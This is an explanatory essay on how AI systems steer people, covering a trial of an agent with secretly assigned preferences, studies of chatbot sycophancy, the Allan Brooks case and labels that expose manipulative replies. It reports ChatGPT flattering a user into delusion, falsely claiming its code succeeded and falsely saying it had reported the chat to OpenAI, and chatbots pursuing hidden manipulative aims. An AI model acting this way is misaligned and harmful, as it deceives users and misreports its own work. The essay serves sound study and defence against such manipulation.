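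The comparison is difficult because farms chose whether to join. Suppose the enrolled farms went from 5.0 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare while the others went from 4.6 to 4.9. A levels adjustment starts from the final gap of 0.6 tonnes and removes the part that recorded differences, such as soil quality, can explain. Difference-in-differences compares the improvements instead, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 tonnes. The levels adjustment goes wrong if better farmers joined and the data don't record how good they are, while difference-in-differences goes wrong if the enrolled farms would have improved faster anyway.

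An estimate for the full membership addresses the board's question about a rollout, but it requires assumptions about farms that never joined. Limiting the estimate to enrolled farms requires fewer assumptions, though the result may not apply to the other farms.

The choice of weighting alone can change the answer. Suppose a farm that grows 900 tonnes gains 2% from the advice, and a farm that grows 100 tonnes gains 10%. If each farm counts equally, the average gain is 6%, well above the board's threshold. If each tonne counts equally, the average gain is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, just below the threshold.

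For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a detailed German account of the trial, quotes the researchers as attributing the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

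### From 86% to 72 points

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers report this as an effect of 72 percentage points.

To see why the two figures are equivalent, call the options A and B. Let *a* be the share of participants who choose A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B. The effect of the lean is *a* − *b*. Participants follow the agent when they choose A in the first case and B in the second, so if the two cases are equally common, the share who follow is:

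f = ½ × [a + (1 − b)] = ½ × [1 + (a − b)]

Rearranging gives a − b = 2f − 1, so when f = 0.86, a − b = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. For example, 86% of experts might choose crop yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14% when the agent favours the alternative.

The 72 points measure the agent's influence better than the 86% does, because some participants would have chosen the agent's option anyway. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices, and the other 28% would have been the same either way. Half of that 28% matched the agent's lean by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

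Often the participant had no earlier opinion for the agent to overcome. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a side, and on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it.

The agent also swayed participants who already had a view. When a participant had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the participant switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed. The 60% is probably based on few cases. Fifty people making four decisions each gives 200 decisions, and if participants spoke first on 23% of them, the agent would have disagreed with them on only about two dozen.

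IT之家 reports that participants' research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. The participants were experts in the method but not in farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience of data analysis.

Expertise may help more when there is a mistake to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring assessment with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, even when this meant finishing less. Experts who scrutinised either way of weighting the farms this closely would have found nothing wrong with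 it.

### How the leans reached the recommendation

The agent's lean had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a rollout when the agent favoured one than when it favoured discontinuing the service, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). By the same formula as before, it corresponds to participants following the agent about 58% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the direct effect could be close to zero or quite large.

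Yet the agent's leanings in the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Both results can be true because the analysis determines the estimate, and the estimate largely determines the recommendation. In the two-farm example, an analyst who counts each farm equally finds a gain of 6% and recommends a rollout, while one who weights by production finds 2.8% and recommends discontinuing the service. Suppose every analyst recommends what their estimate implies, and only the weighting affects which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. If analysts follow the agent's preference on weighting 86% of the time, that preference will predict 86% of the recommendations, and the agent's preference on the recommendation will have no effect.

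Participants already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with when they reached the recommendation, so there was little left to argue about. The prompt also told the agent to give way when the data were clearly against it. The researchers tested whether the agent could get participants to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. It raised the chance that they would by 23 percentage points, but again the result wasn't significant (p = 0.110).

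The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis and is imprecise. Four leans with two options each make 16 combinations, so on average only about three participants shared each one. Even so, the figure suggests a practical problem for anyone who reviews an analysis. A company that wanted a particular recommendation could leave it out of the system prompt and just tell the agent to prefer certain measures and methods. A reviewer who checked whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would find that it did.

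### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

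Nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people who talked to a strongly partisan chatbot recognised its bias, but a preference for difference-in-differences is much harder to notice than radical politics.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The trial supports this, but the 15% is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts can leave the agent out of their justification without denying that it influenced them. An analyst asked to justify a method normally gives reasons for it rather than naming whoever suggested it. Someone who learned the same argument from a textbook might not mention the textbook either.

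The ownership rating is also hard to interpret. Participants ran the analysis, accepted each choice and put their names to the result, so calling it mostly their own isn't clearly a mistake. But if "my own" means they would have reached the same recommendation without the agent's preferences, many were probably wrong.

An older experiment on estate agents, which The Transmitter recounts, showed more clearly that people can be influenced without acknowledging it. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices and asked them to value the homes. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices influenced them about as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

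Participants in the Anthropic trial couldn't have told by introspection whether the agent had changed their decisions either, because they would have had to know what they would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. The researchers could estimate the agent's effect only by comparing people who received different leans.

### Was the deference harmful?

Both options were defensible on every decision, so following the agent didn't make anyone's analysis wrong, and the trial doesn't necessarily show that experts surrender their judgement to AI. A busy analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms can reasonably accept a colleague's suggestion, and most people would call that delegation.

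The agent was also good at the rest of the job. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. An analyst who has just watched an agent write correct code has some reason to trust its advice, but more reason to trust its code than its view on whether a small farm should count as much as a large one, since that question depends partly on what the cooperative values.

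In an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas Smith argues that deferring to a better adviser is often rational. But he worries about people doing so for a whole career, in institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation. Even if each decision to defer is sound, together they may erode the judgement that human control depends on. The trial lasted about an hour, so it can't test this long-term effect.

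Some features of the trial probably made the effect larger than it would be at work. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) quotes the management scholar Nicolai Foss, who points out that hidden instructions "deliberately amplified" the agent's preferences and that the decision had no real consequences. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) calls the task low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them.

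*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some evidence for Lasser's suspicion. In five experiments with 3,132 people, the AI gave deliberately wrong advice on difficult questions. With the AI available, participants answered more questions, were correct about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the advice less and admitted ignorance more, though still far less than people without the AI. Higher stakes would therefore probably reduce deference to the AI but not eliminate it.

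The trial's other weaknesses matter less for the main result than for the rest. The researchers excluded some recruits, which would be a problem if people who resisted the agent were more likely to be excluded. They also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but no reasonable analysis would make the main result, 86% across some 200 decisions, consistent with chance. The direct effect on the recommendation is much closer to the usual threshold for significance, so it is more vulnerable to these weaknesses.

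The trial couldn't test whether the analysts would have resisted an agent that argued for a bad option, but an experiment with members of the public gives reason to doubt it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, and the other two had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Participants considered everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, with one option designed to be best and three to be worse. The hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Most people who consulted an adviser with the hidden aim still called it helpful.

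The stronger reason to worry about the analysts is that other people rely on their independence. Foss argues that if three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI system, their agreement may only reflect shared premises. This danger exists even without a hidden prompt, because the agent has a default slant on these questions too. When it was assigned no lean, it chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 runs.

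Suppose three analysts each choose between two equally defensible methods. If they choose independently and at random, all three will agree 25% of the time. If their agents share a preference and each analyst follows it 86% of the time, all three will agree 0.86³ + 0.14³, or about 64% of the time. A manager would see more agreement without having any more evidence. People may follow an agent's ordinary preferences less often than preferences it has been told to argue for, but the trial didn't measure this.

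### Separating good reasons from deference

Participants may have followed the agent because its arguments convinced them, because they took its preference as expert advice, or because objecting would have meant more work. Any of these reasons would explain the 86%. The repeated arguments don't settle the question, since people can adopt an argument before or after making a choice. The researchers leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

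A follow-up could separate these explanations by varying what the agent provides. Each participant would first record a tentative choice, and the agent would then respond in one of four ways, picked at random:

| The agent provides | What frequent following would suggest |
|---|---|
| A preference with no reasons | Deference or convenience |
| Reasons for one option and no preference | Persuasion by the reasons |
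| Equally strong reasons for both options, and a preference | Deference or convenience |
| Reasons for one option, and a preference for it | Any of the three, as in the trial |

Researchers could rule out convenience as an explanation by having the software keep the code for both options ready, so that either choice took one click. If participants then followed a bare preference 60% of the time and one-sided reasons 80% of the time, the effects would be 20 and 60 points respectively, and the reasons would be the more important cause.

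The researchers could also vary the quality of the agent's arguments. Independent statisticians would rate the arguments in advance, and the agent would give strong ones to some participants and weak ones to others. Participants who weigh the arguments should follow the weak ones less often, while those who defer to the agent should follow both about equally.

Even if good reasons explained the whole effect, the coin flip would still have determined most of the choices. A different flip would have given the same analyst equally honest reasons for the other option. Each person may have responded sensibly to the arguments they heard, but those were mainly the arguments for one option, much as readers of the slanted history summaries saw mainly one side. On Susser and colleagues' view, the secret aim would make this manipulation even though every argument was honest.

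Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest case for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The condition with reasons for both options would also test the first of these remedies. If participants heard both cases and still followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, balanced arguments alone would not be enough.

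## Users who steer a chatbot by their own prompts

Users who steer a chatbot with their own prompts can read the text that steers it, unlike the analysts in Anthropic's trial, who couldn't read the preferences in the agent's system prompt. But users often don't mean to steer the chatbot, and they don't recognise that a question showing which answer they hope for can work like an instruction.

### How a question becomes a loop

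Suppose a gardener notices that the tomato plants on the shelf with the radio are taller than the rest, and asks a chatbot, "Doesn't music make plants grow faster?" People who ask a question this way usually expect a yes, and training rewards replies that people like. The chatbot calls it a sharp observation and explains that vibrations can affect plants, but doesn't ask whether the shelf is next to a window, where extra light could explain the difference.

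In the second turn, the gardener writes, "So I may have found something botanists missed." The context window now contains the theory, the gardener's growing excitement and the chatbot's own praise. A sceptical reply is less likely because it would clash with that praise. The chatbot says that the idea deserves a proper experiment.

In the third turn, the gardener proposes a game in which the chatbot plays a lab partner who has to name the effect. The chatbot picks a name and, as a lab partner might, adds that the early results look strong, although there are no results. The gardener could read this as part of the game or as a finding, because the chatbot doesn't indicate where the game ends.

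Finally, the gardener writes, "Be honest, is this real?" and the lab partner says yes. The question comes in the same context window as three rounds of agreement, with a premise that nobody has withdrawn, even though it sounds like a step outside the game.

To use invented numbers, suppose the chatbot is equally likely to endorse or question the theory at first, and each agreeing exchange doubles the odds of another endorsement. By the fourth turn, the odds are 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of endorsement. The gardener asks the most careful question when the chatbot is least likely to answer critically. If the gardener had started a new chat with "Why might plants on one shelf grow taller?", the chatbot would probably have mentioned light in its first reply.

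### Revealing a belief and asking for support

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested the start of this loop. They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Every prompt stated an opinion and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also explicitly asked for reasons and evidence, either supporting the opinion or challenging it.

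Each opinion was paired with its opposite, so a model that ignored the user and always answered yes or no would match the user's request or belief 50% of the time. When the prompt explicitly asked the model to support or challenge an opinion, the answers followed the request in 63–84% of cases, depending on the topic. When the prompt only revealed the user's belief, the answers matched it in 43–57% of cases. Revealing a belief alone had a statistically significant effect on four topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference.

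Open requests also changed answers on factual topics. Let *a* be the share of answers that follow the request when it points to the truth, and *c* the share that follow it when it points away. The overall share is r = ½(a + c), and since *a* can't exceed 1, *c* must be at least 2r − 1. For the statement that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, r was 75%, so the models gave the wrong answer at least half the time when the request pointed to it. For the statement that DNA carries genetic information, r was 63%, so they did this at least 26% of the time. Some of the answers about triangles are defensible because the models cited curved surfaces, where the angles add up to something else, but the answers about DNA are harder to defend.

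The effect of a belief alone is small partly because the scoring counts a balanced answer as a failure to agree. On abortion, 51% of answers matched the user's belief, 40% opposed it and the rest were balanced. Of the answers that took a side, 56% agreed with the user.

A user's stated leaning has a larger effect on which arguments a chatbot raises than on its yes-or-no answer, so the answer alone doesn't show the full effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people say which way they leaned on economic and social decisions, then discuss them with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. A user can therefore get a fairly neutral verdict with one-sided reasons.

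### Allan Brooks's discovery

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery. The New York Times analysed more than 3,000 pages of his chats with ChatGPT, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reproduces its report. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dates and more quotations.

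On 6 May, Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video with his son. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, said the replies turned from accurate to flattering at this point. After 36 messages, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "pierced the veil". It called his idea that numbers could change over time "chronoarithmics".

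Brooks had doubts from the first evening. He hadn't finished high school, and he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy," and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world. He was right to ask for reality checks, and did so more than 50 times over the three weeks, but he asked the same chatbot in the same conversation. On 13 May, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a "role-playing loop" that existed only within the conversation. It replied that it wasn't role-playing and that he was "deep in the woods of something real".

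Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to test the theory on encryption and, when they made little progress, falsely reported success. Brooks couldn't read the code well enough to tell. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the Times, said it mixed up the technical and everyday meanings of terms. ChatGPT then told Brooks that the security of banks and governments was at risk. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, Canadian police and dozens of experts, but almost nobody replied. ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious the findings were and suggested that an agency was probably watching him.

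After this explanation, Brooks could no longer tell from his own observations that he was wrong, because a reply from an expert would have confirmed the theory and silence seemed to confirm it too. He slept and ate little, and began checking the street for a black van.

He first described the theory enthusiastically to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern Einstein if it worked. On 24 May, realising that his earlier questions had been leading, he described the claims neutrally in a new chat and asked how likely they were to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that they were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He carried messages between the two chatbots for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded.

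ChatGPT's later apology was no more reliable than its praise. Once Brooks was angry, ChatGPT agreed that it was dangerous and had deceived him, again repeating what he had just said. It also claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole transcript, found this claim so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now make such reports. It could not, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

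Adler also ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label text automatically, on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as praise for Brooks's uniqueness. Brooks noticed this during the episode and asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become. Its reply was a cheerful yes. Noticing the slant did not stop it from influencing him, as in Fisher and colleagues' experiment with partisan chatbots.

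### The GPT-4o update and Brooks's lawsuit

Brooks was using GPT-4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to this model because it flattered users too much. The update, released in late April 2025, was meant to please users with more personal replies, but they complained that it praised everything they wrote. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "it glazes too much", and within days the company went back to an earlier version, which it described as more balanced.

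Brooks asked about pi roughly a week after OpenAI withdrew the update that some accounts treat as the cause of his experience, so the replies that misled him came from the supposedly more balanced version. The update made an existing tendency obvious enough for users to complain, but the tendency remained after OpenAI removed the update.

Brooks sued OpenAI and Altman in November 2025. He alleges that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without enough safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

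A complaint gives one side's account, so the lawsuit is not in itself evidence of how OpenAI tested or designed the model. Forty-two US states raised similar concerns about the whole industry in 2025, when they demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", according to Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*.

### Could a rational user be misled?

Two groups of researchers worked out how a perfectly rational user would respond to a sycophantic chatbot, to test whether only careless or unwell people could end up in Brooks's situation.

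Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a biased choice of examples. A user sees some data d₀ and settles on a hypothesis h\*. The chatbot then produces a further example d₁ that fits h\*, when an honest source would draw one from the real world. The user takes it for independent evidence. Averaged over all the hypotheses such users might hold and all the examples they might receive:

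E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

After the conversation, the users as a group are no closer to the truth than before, but each is more certain because they keep seeing examples that fit their own guess.

Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". If the chatbot then shows them 8-10-12, the numbers fit that guess and they learn nothing, but 2-8-14 would show them that the guess is wrong. After three rounds, 5.9% of those with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot had found the rule, and their confidence had risen by 5 points out of 100. Among those shown randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. A chatbot told to confirm people's guesses gave about the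 same results as the ordinary one. More people in the random group dropped out before the final rating, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap in confidence.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. The user starts at even odds between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot chooses one of two facts to report. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. Each reported fact shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the claim it supports, so hearing twelve more facts for the false claim than for the true one would make the user over 99% sure of the false claim (1.5¹² ≈ 130).

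If the chatbot always flatters and is free to lie, half of the users end up certain of the falsehood. A rule against lying helps but doesn't solve the problem. The chatbot has two true facts to choose from, each with a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. When a user voices the false claim, at least one fact supports it 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When the user voices the true claim, both facts support the falsehood only 0.4² = 16% of the time. A user who voices the false claim with probability q therefore hears a fact that supports it with probability 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q). When q is above about 0.71, most of the true facts the user hears support the falsehood.

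Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to estimate how much. These users were misled far less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot. If the chatbot could lie, the risk rose until it flattered in about half of its replies, then fell, because users could detect the flattery and discount it. If it could report only true facts, the risk kept rising with its sycophancy, probably because a slanted choice of facts is harder to detect. A user who starts at even odds and has a correct picture of the chatbot will reach odds of 99 to 1 on a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. This limit does not apply to users who assume that the chatbot is impartial.

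So a rational user can be misled, mainly by being wrong about the chatbot. The simulated users had no other source of information, while real users can consult friends, search engines and other chatbots. For example, one neutral conversation with Gemini ended Brooks's belief.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are the best evidence that ordinary conversations usually don't go this way. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. The sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the effect shrank but didn't reverse.

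The results differ partly because the chatbot had different things to offer. In the number puzzle, it supplied only examples, so a biased choice of examples ruined its whole contribution. In the decisions, even a slanted reply usually contained something useful that the user hadn't considered. The chats also lasted at most four minutes, with a new topic each time, so the loop had little time to develop. An average over 30 everyday decisions is weak evidence about the few people who discuss one idea for weeks.

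### Why Brooks's conversation went so far

Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he may still have been vulnerable. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist didn't think he had been psychotic. Vasan worked from a transcript and the therapist met him only afterwards, so neither can be sure what state he was in that May. He also used more cannabis as the conversation became more stressful, so the chat may have added to his vulnerability.

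Something about the person or the situation must matter, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT that spring and few had an experience like this. His friends also played a part, because several were excited by the screenshots he sent them, and their excitement looked like independent support.

The model was inclined to agree because people rate replies during training, and they tend to like flattery. The Times journalists gave excerpts of the conversation, each under 20 messages long, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from, so the tendency isn't peculiar to OpenAI. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both models confirmed his breakthroughs and told him to eat.

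This small test is the most informative evidence in the case because Gemini rejected the theory when Brooks described it neutrally in a new chat, but endorsed it when it had to continue his conversation with ChatGPT. The two versions of Gemini may not have been identical, and the journalists tried only some excerpts. Still, the text already in the conversation seems to have mattered more than which company's model continued it. ChatGPT had written most of that text, over a million words to Brooks's 90,000, so a few hopeful questions from him led to a long record of enthusiastic replies.

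Toner suspected that stored memories made this worse. OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats (reports differ on whether this began in February or April 2025), so Brooks could no longer start fresh by opening a new chat. Memory wasn't necessary, since Claude and Gemini played along in the replay without any of his earlier chats. But memory may have kept the story going from one day to the next, and nobody has repeated the conversation with it turned off.

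### How common such episodes are

The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps run, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, according to Chandra and colleagues. That count is a minimum, and it doesn't show how common such cases are.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of real conversations, and evidence that such distortion had happened in 0.048%. At a hundred million conversations a day, these would be 76,000 and 48,000 conversations. The rates are per conversation, not per person, so one user could account for many of them.

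Rates this small are also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If an automated classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if no user had lost touch with reality. Researchers at Stanford University recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions that come from AI labelling, and more manual checks. Adler, quoted in an article from Santa Clara University, also warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

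### How newer models respond

Moore and colleagues extended the Times journalists' idea to 18 people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. They took 589 excerpts from real conversations, mostly about 20 messages long, and had newer models write the next reply to each. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The table shows how often replies fell into the delusional category.

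| Model | Delusional replies |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

OpenAI's models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Across companies, newer or larger models weren't reliably better. The test doesn't include models from late 2026.

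Moore and colleagues chose these passages because the original replies were harmful, and a second random draw from the same model will often be milder. GPT-4o's fall from 86% to 50% is therefore not an improvement, since the model is largely the same. The test also left out the original products' system prompts and memories, so it may underestimate how often users see harmful replies. It could also overestimate this, since with a more careful model, the conversation might never have gotten that far.

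Each additional 100 earlier messages in a conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies were delusional. Brooks exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, so tests with 20 messages of context probably miss much of the risk for the heaviest users. The judging model agreed with human labels 78% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 still holds.

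### What users assume about a chatbot's motives

Users also bring expectations that never appear in the prompt. Brooks had relied on ChatGPT for recipes, work emails and advice during his divorce, and said that he "always felt like it was right". *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness* (Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of how much such expectations matter. Some participants were told that an AI had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had no motives, before they all talked to the same AI.

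Participants who believed the AI cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model. The researchers also saw signs of a feedback loop, in which the conversation reinforced people's expectations. A person who expects kindness probably writes more warmly, and if the model continues the text in the same tone, the expectation seems to be confirmed.

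The experiment is old for this field, and it measured how people saw the AI, not whether it misled them. Conlon and Schwardmann's data suggest that accurate expectations can protect people. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings after a chat than those who used it less. Regular users may have learned to expect flattery and discount it. But frequent users may also differ from other people in other ways, and experience did not protect Brooks, who had used ChatGPT for years.

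## Warnings and labels that reveal the steering

Telling users about hidden steering may not always reduce its effect. In the earlier experiment with partisan chatbots, participants who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't, but the researchers hadn't randomly decided who would notice. Two studies from 2026 did randomly decide whom to tell, and their results seem to conflict. Explaining the bias of a writing assistant made no measurable difference, while labels on a manipulative chatbot's replies removed most of its effect.

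### A writing assistant with an opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University tested autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. Their paper, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In its two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays in an app that worked like an ordinary word processor (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

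In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group received suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The suggestions were about 24 words long and appeared as people typed, and they could press tab to add them to the essay. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help.

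On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their views shifted too. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may have differed from the control group from the start. But a suggestion can also affect an essay without being accepted, by raising a point that the writer then puts in their own words.

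The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's views weeks earlier. GPT-4 then made suggestions with a liberal or conservative lean, depending on the topic. Participants' views moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's didn't move.

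Few people noticed the influence. Dolan reports that most said the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither explanation reduced the shift.

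This result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If the second experiment had four groups of about 274 people and answers had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.17 points. If the suggestions again moved people by half a point, a warning that removed three-quarters of that shift (0.38 points) would have been easy to detect, but one that removed a quarter (0.13 points) could have gone unnoticed.

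### The chatbot behind the labels

The chatbot in the other study came from an earlier experiment. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to discuss an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the system prompt gave the model a hidden aim and a choice of manipulative tactics. The aim could be harmful, such as steering people towards sponsored products, or prosocial, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. In the others, the prompt asked for balanced advice.

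According to the first version of the paper, from March 2026, beliefs moved an average of 5.8 points towards the hidden aim, compared with 1.4 points after balanced advice. This is a small effect overall (d = 0.20), but beliefs moved about 10 points towards the harmful aims and slightly away from the prosocial ones. Many participants probably already agreed that rest and privacy matter, which left the prosocial chatbot little room to move them further, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that harmful arguments are more persuasive.

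Giving the model details of each person's personality and values made no detectable difference. A later version of the paper leaves these comparisons out, so they deserve some caution.

### Labels during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, used a version of this chatbot that always had a harmful aim. They chose the eight statements on which beliefs had shifted most in the earlier experiment, covering topics such as overwork, trusting companies with personal data, and using AI for mental health support. Each of the 488 American participants picked a topic from a shortlist of those where they had the lowest agreement and confidence, then exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot.

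Everyone talked to the same manipulative chatbot, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The control group of 250 people used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, an interface that worked as follows:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. It named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social), and tags appeared on any earlier replies that had used a tactic.
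2. From then on, every reply with a manipulative tactic had a small tag underneath.
3. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and revealed the hidden aim behind it.
4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label showed the share of replies with a tactic, listed the hidden aims and described what a better assistant would have done.

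In an invented example, someone asks how to fit more work into the week, and the chatbot replies, "The people who get promoted in your field answer emails at night." The tag would read "social". Clicking it would highlight the sentence, explain that comparisons with peers can make people afraid of falling behind, and reveal that the chatbot aimed to put productivity ahead of well-being.

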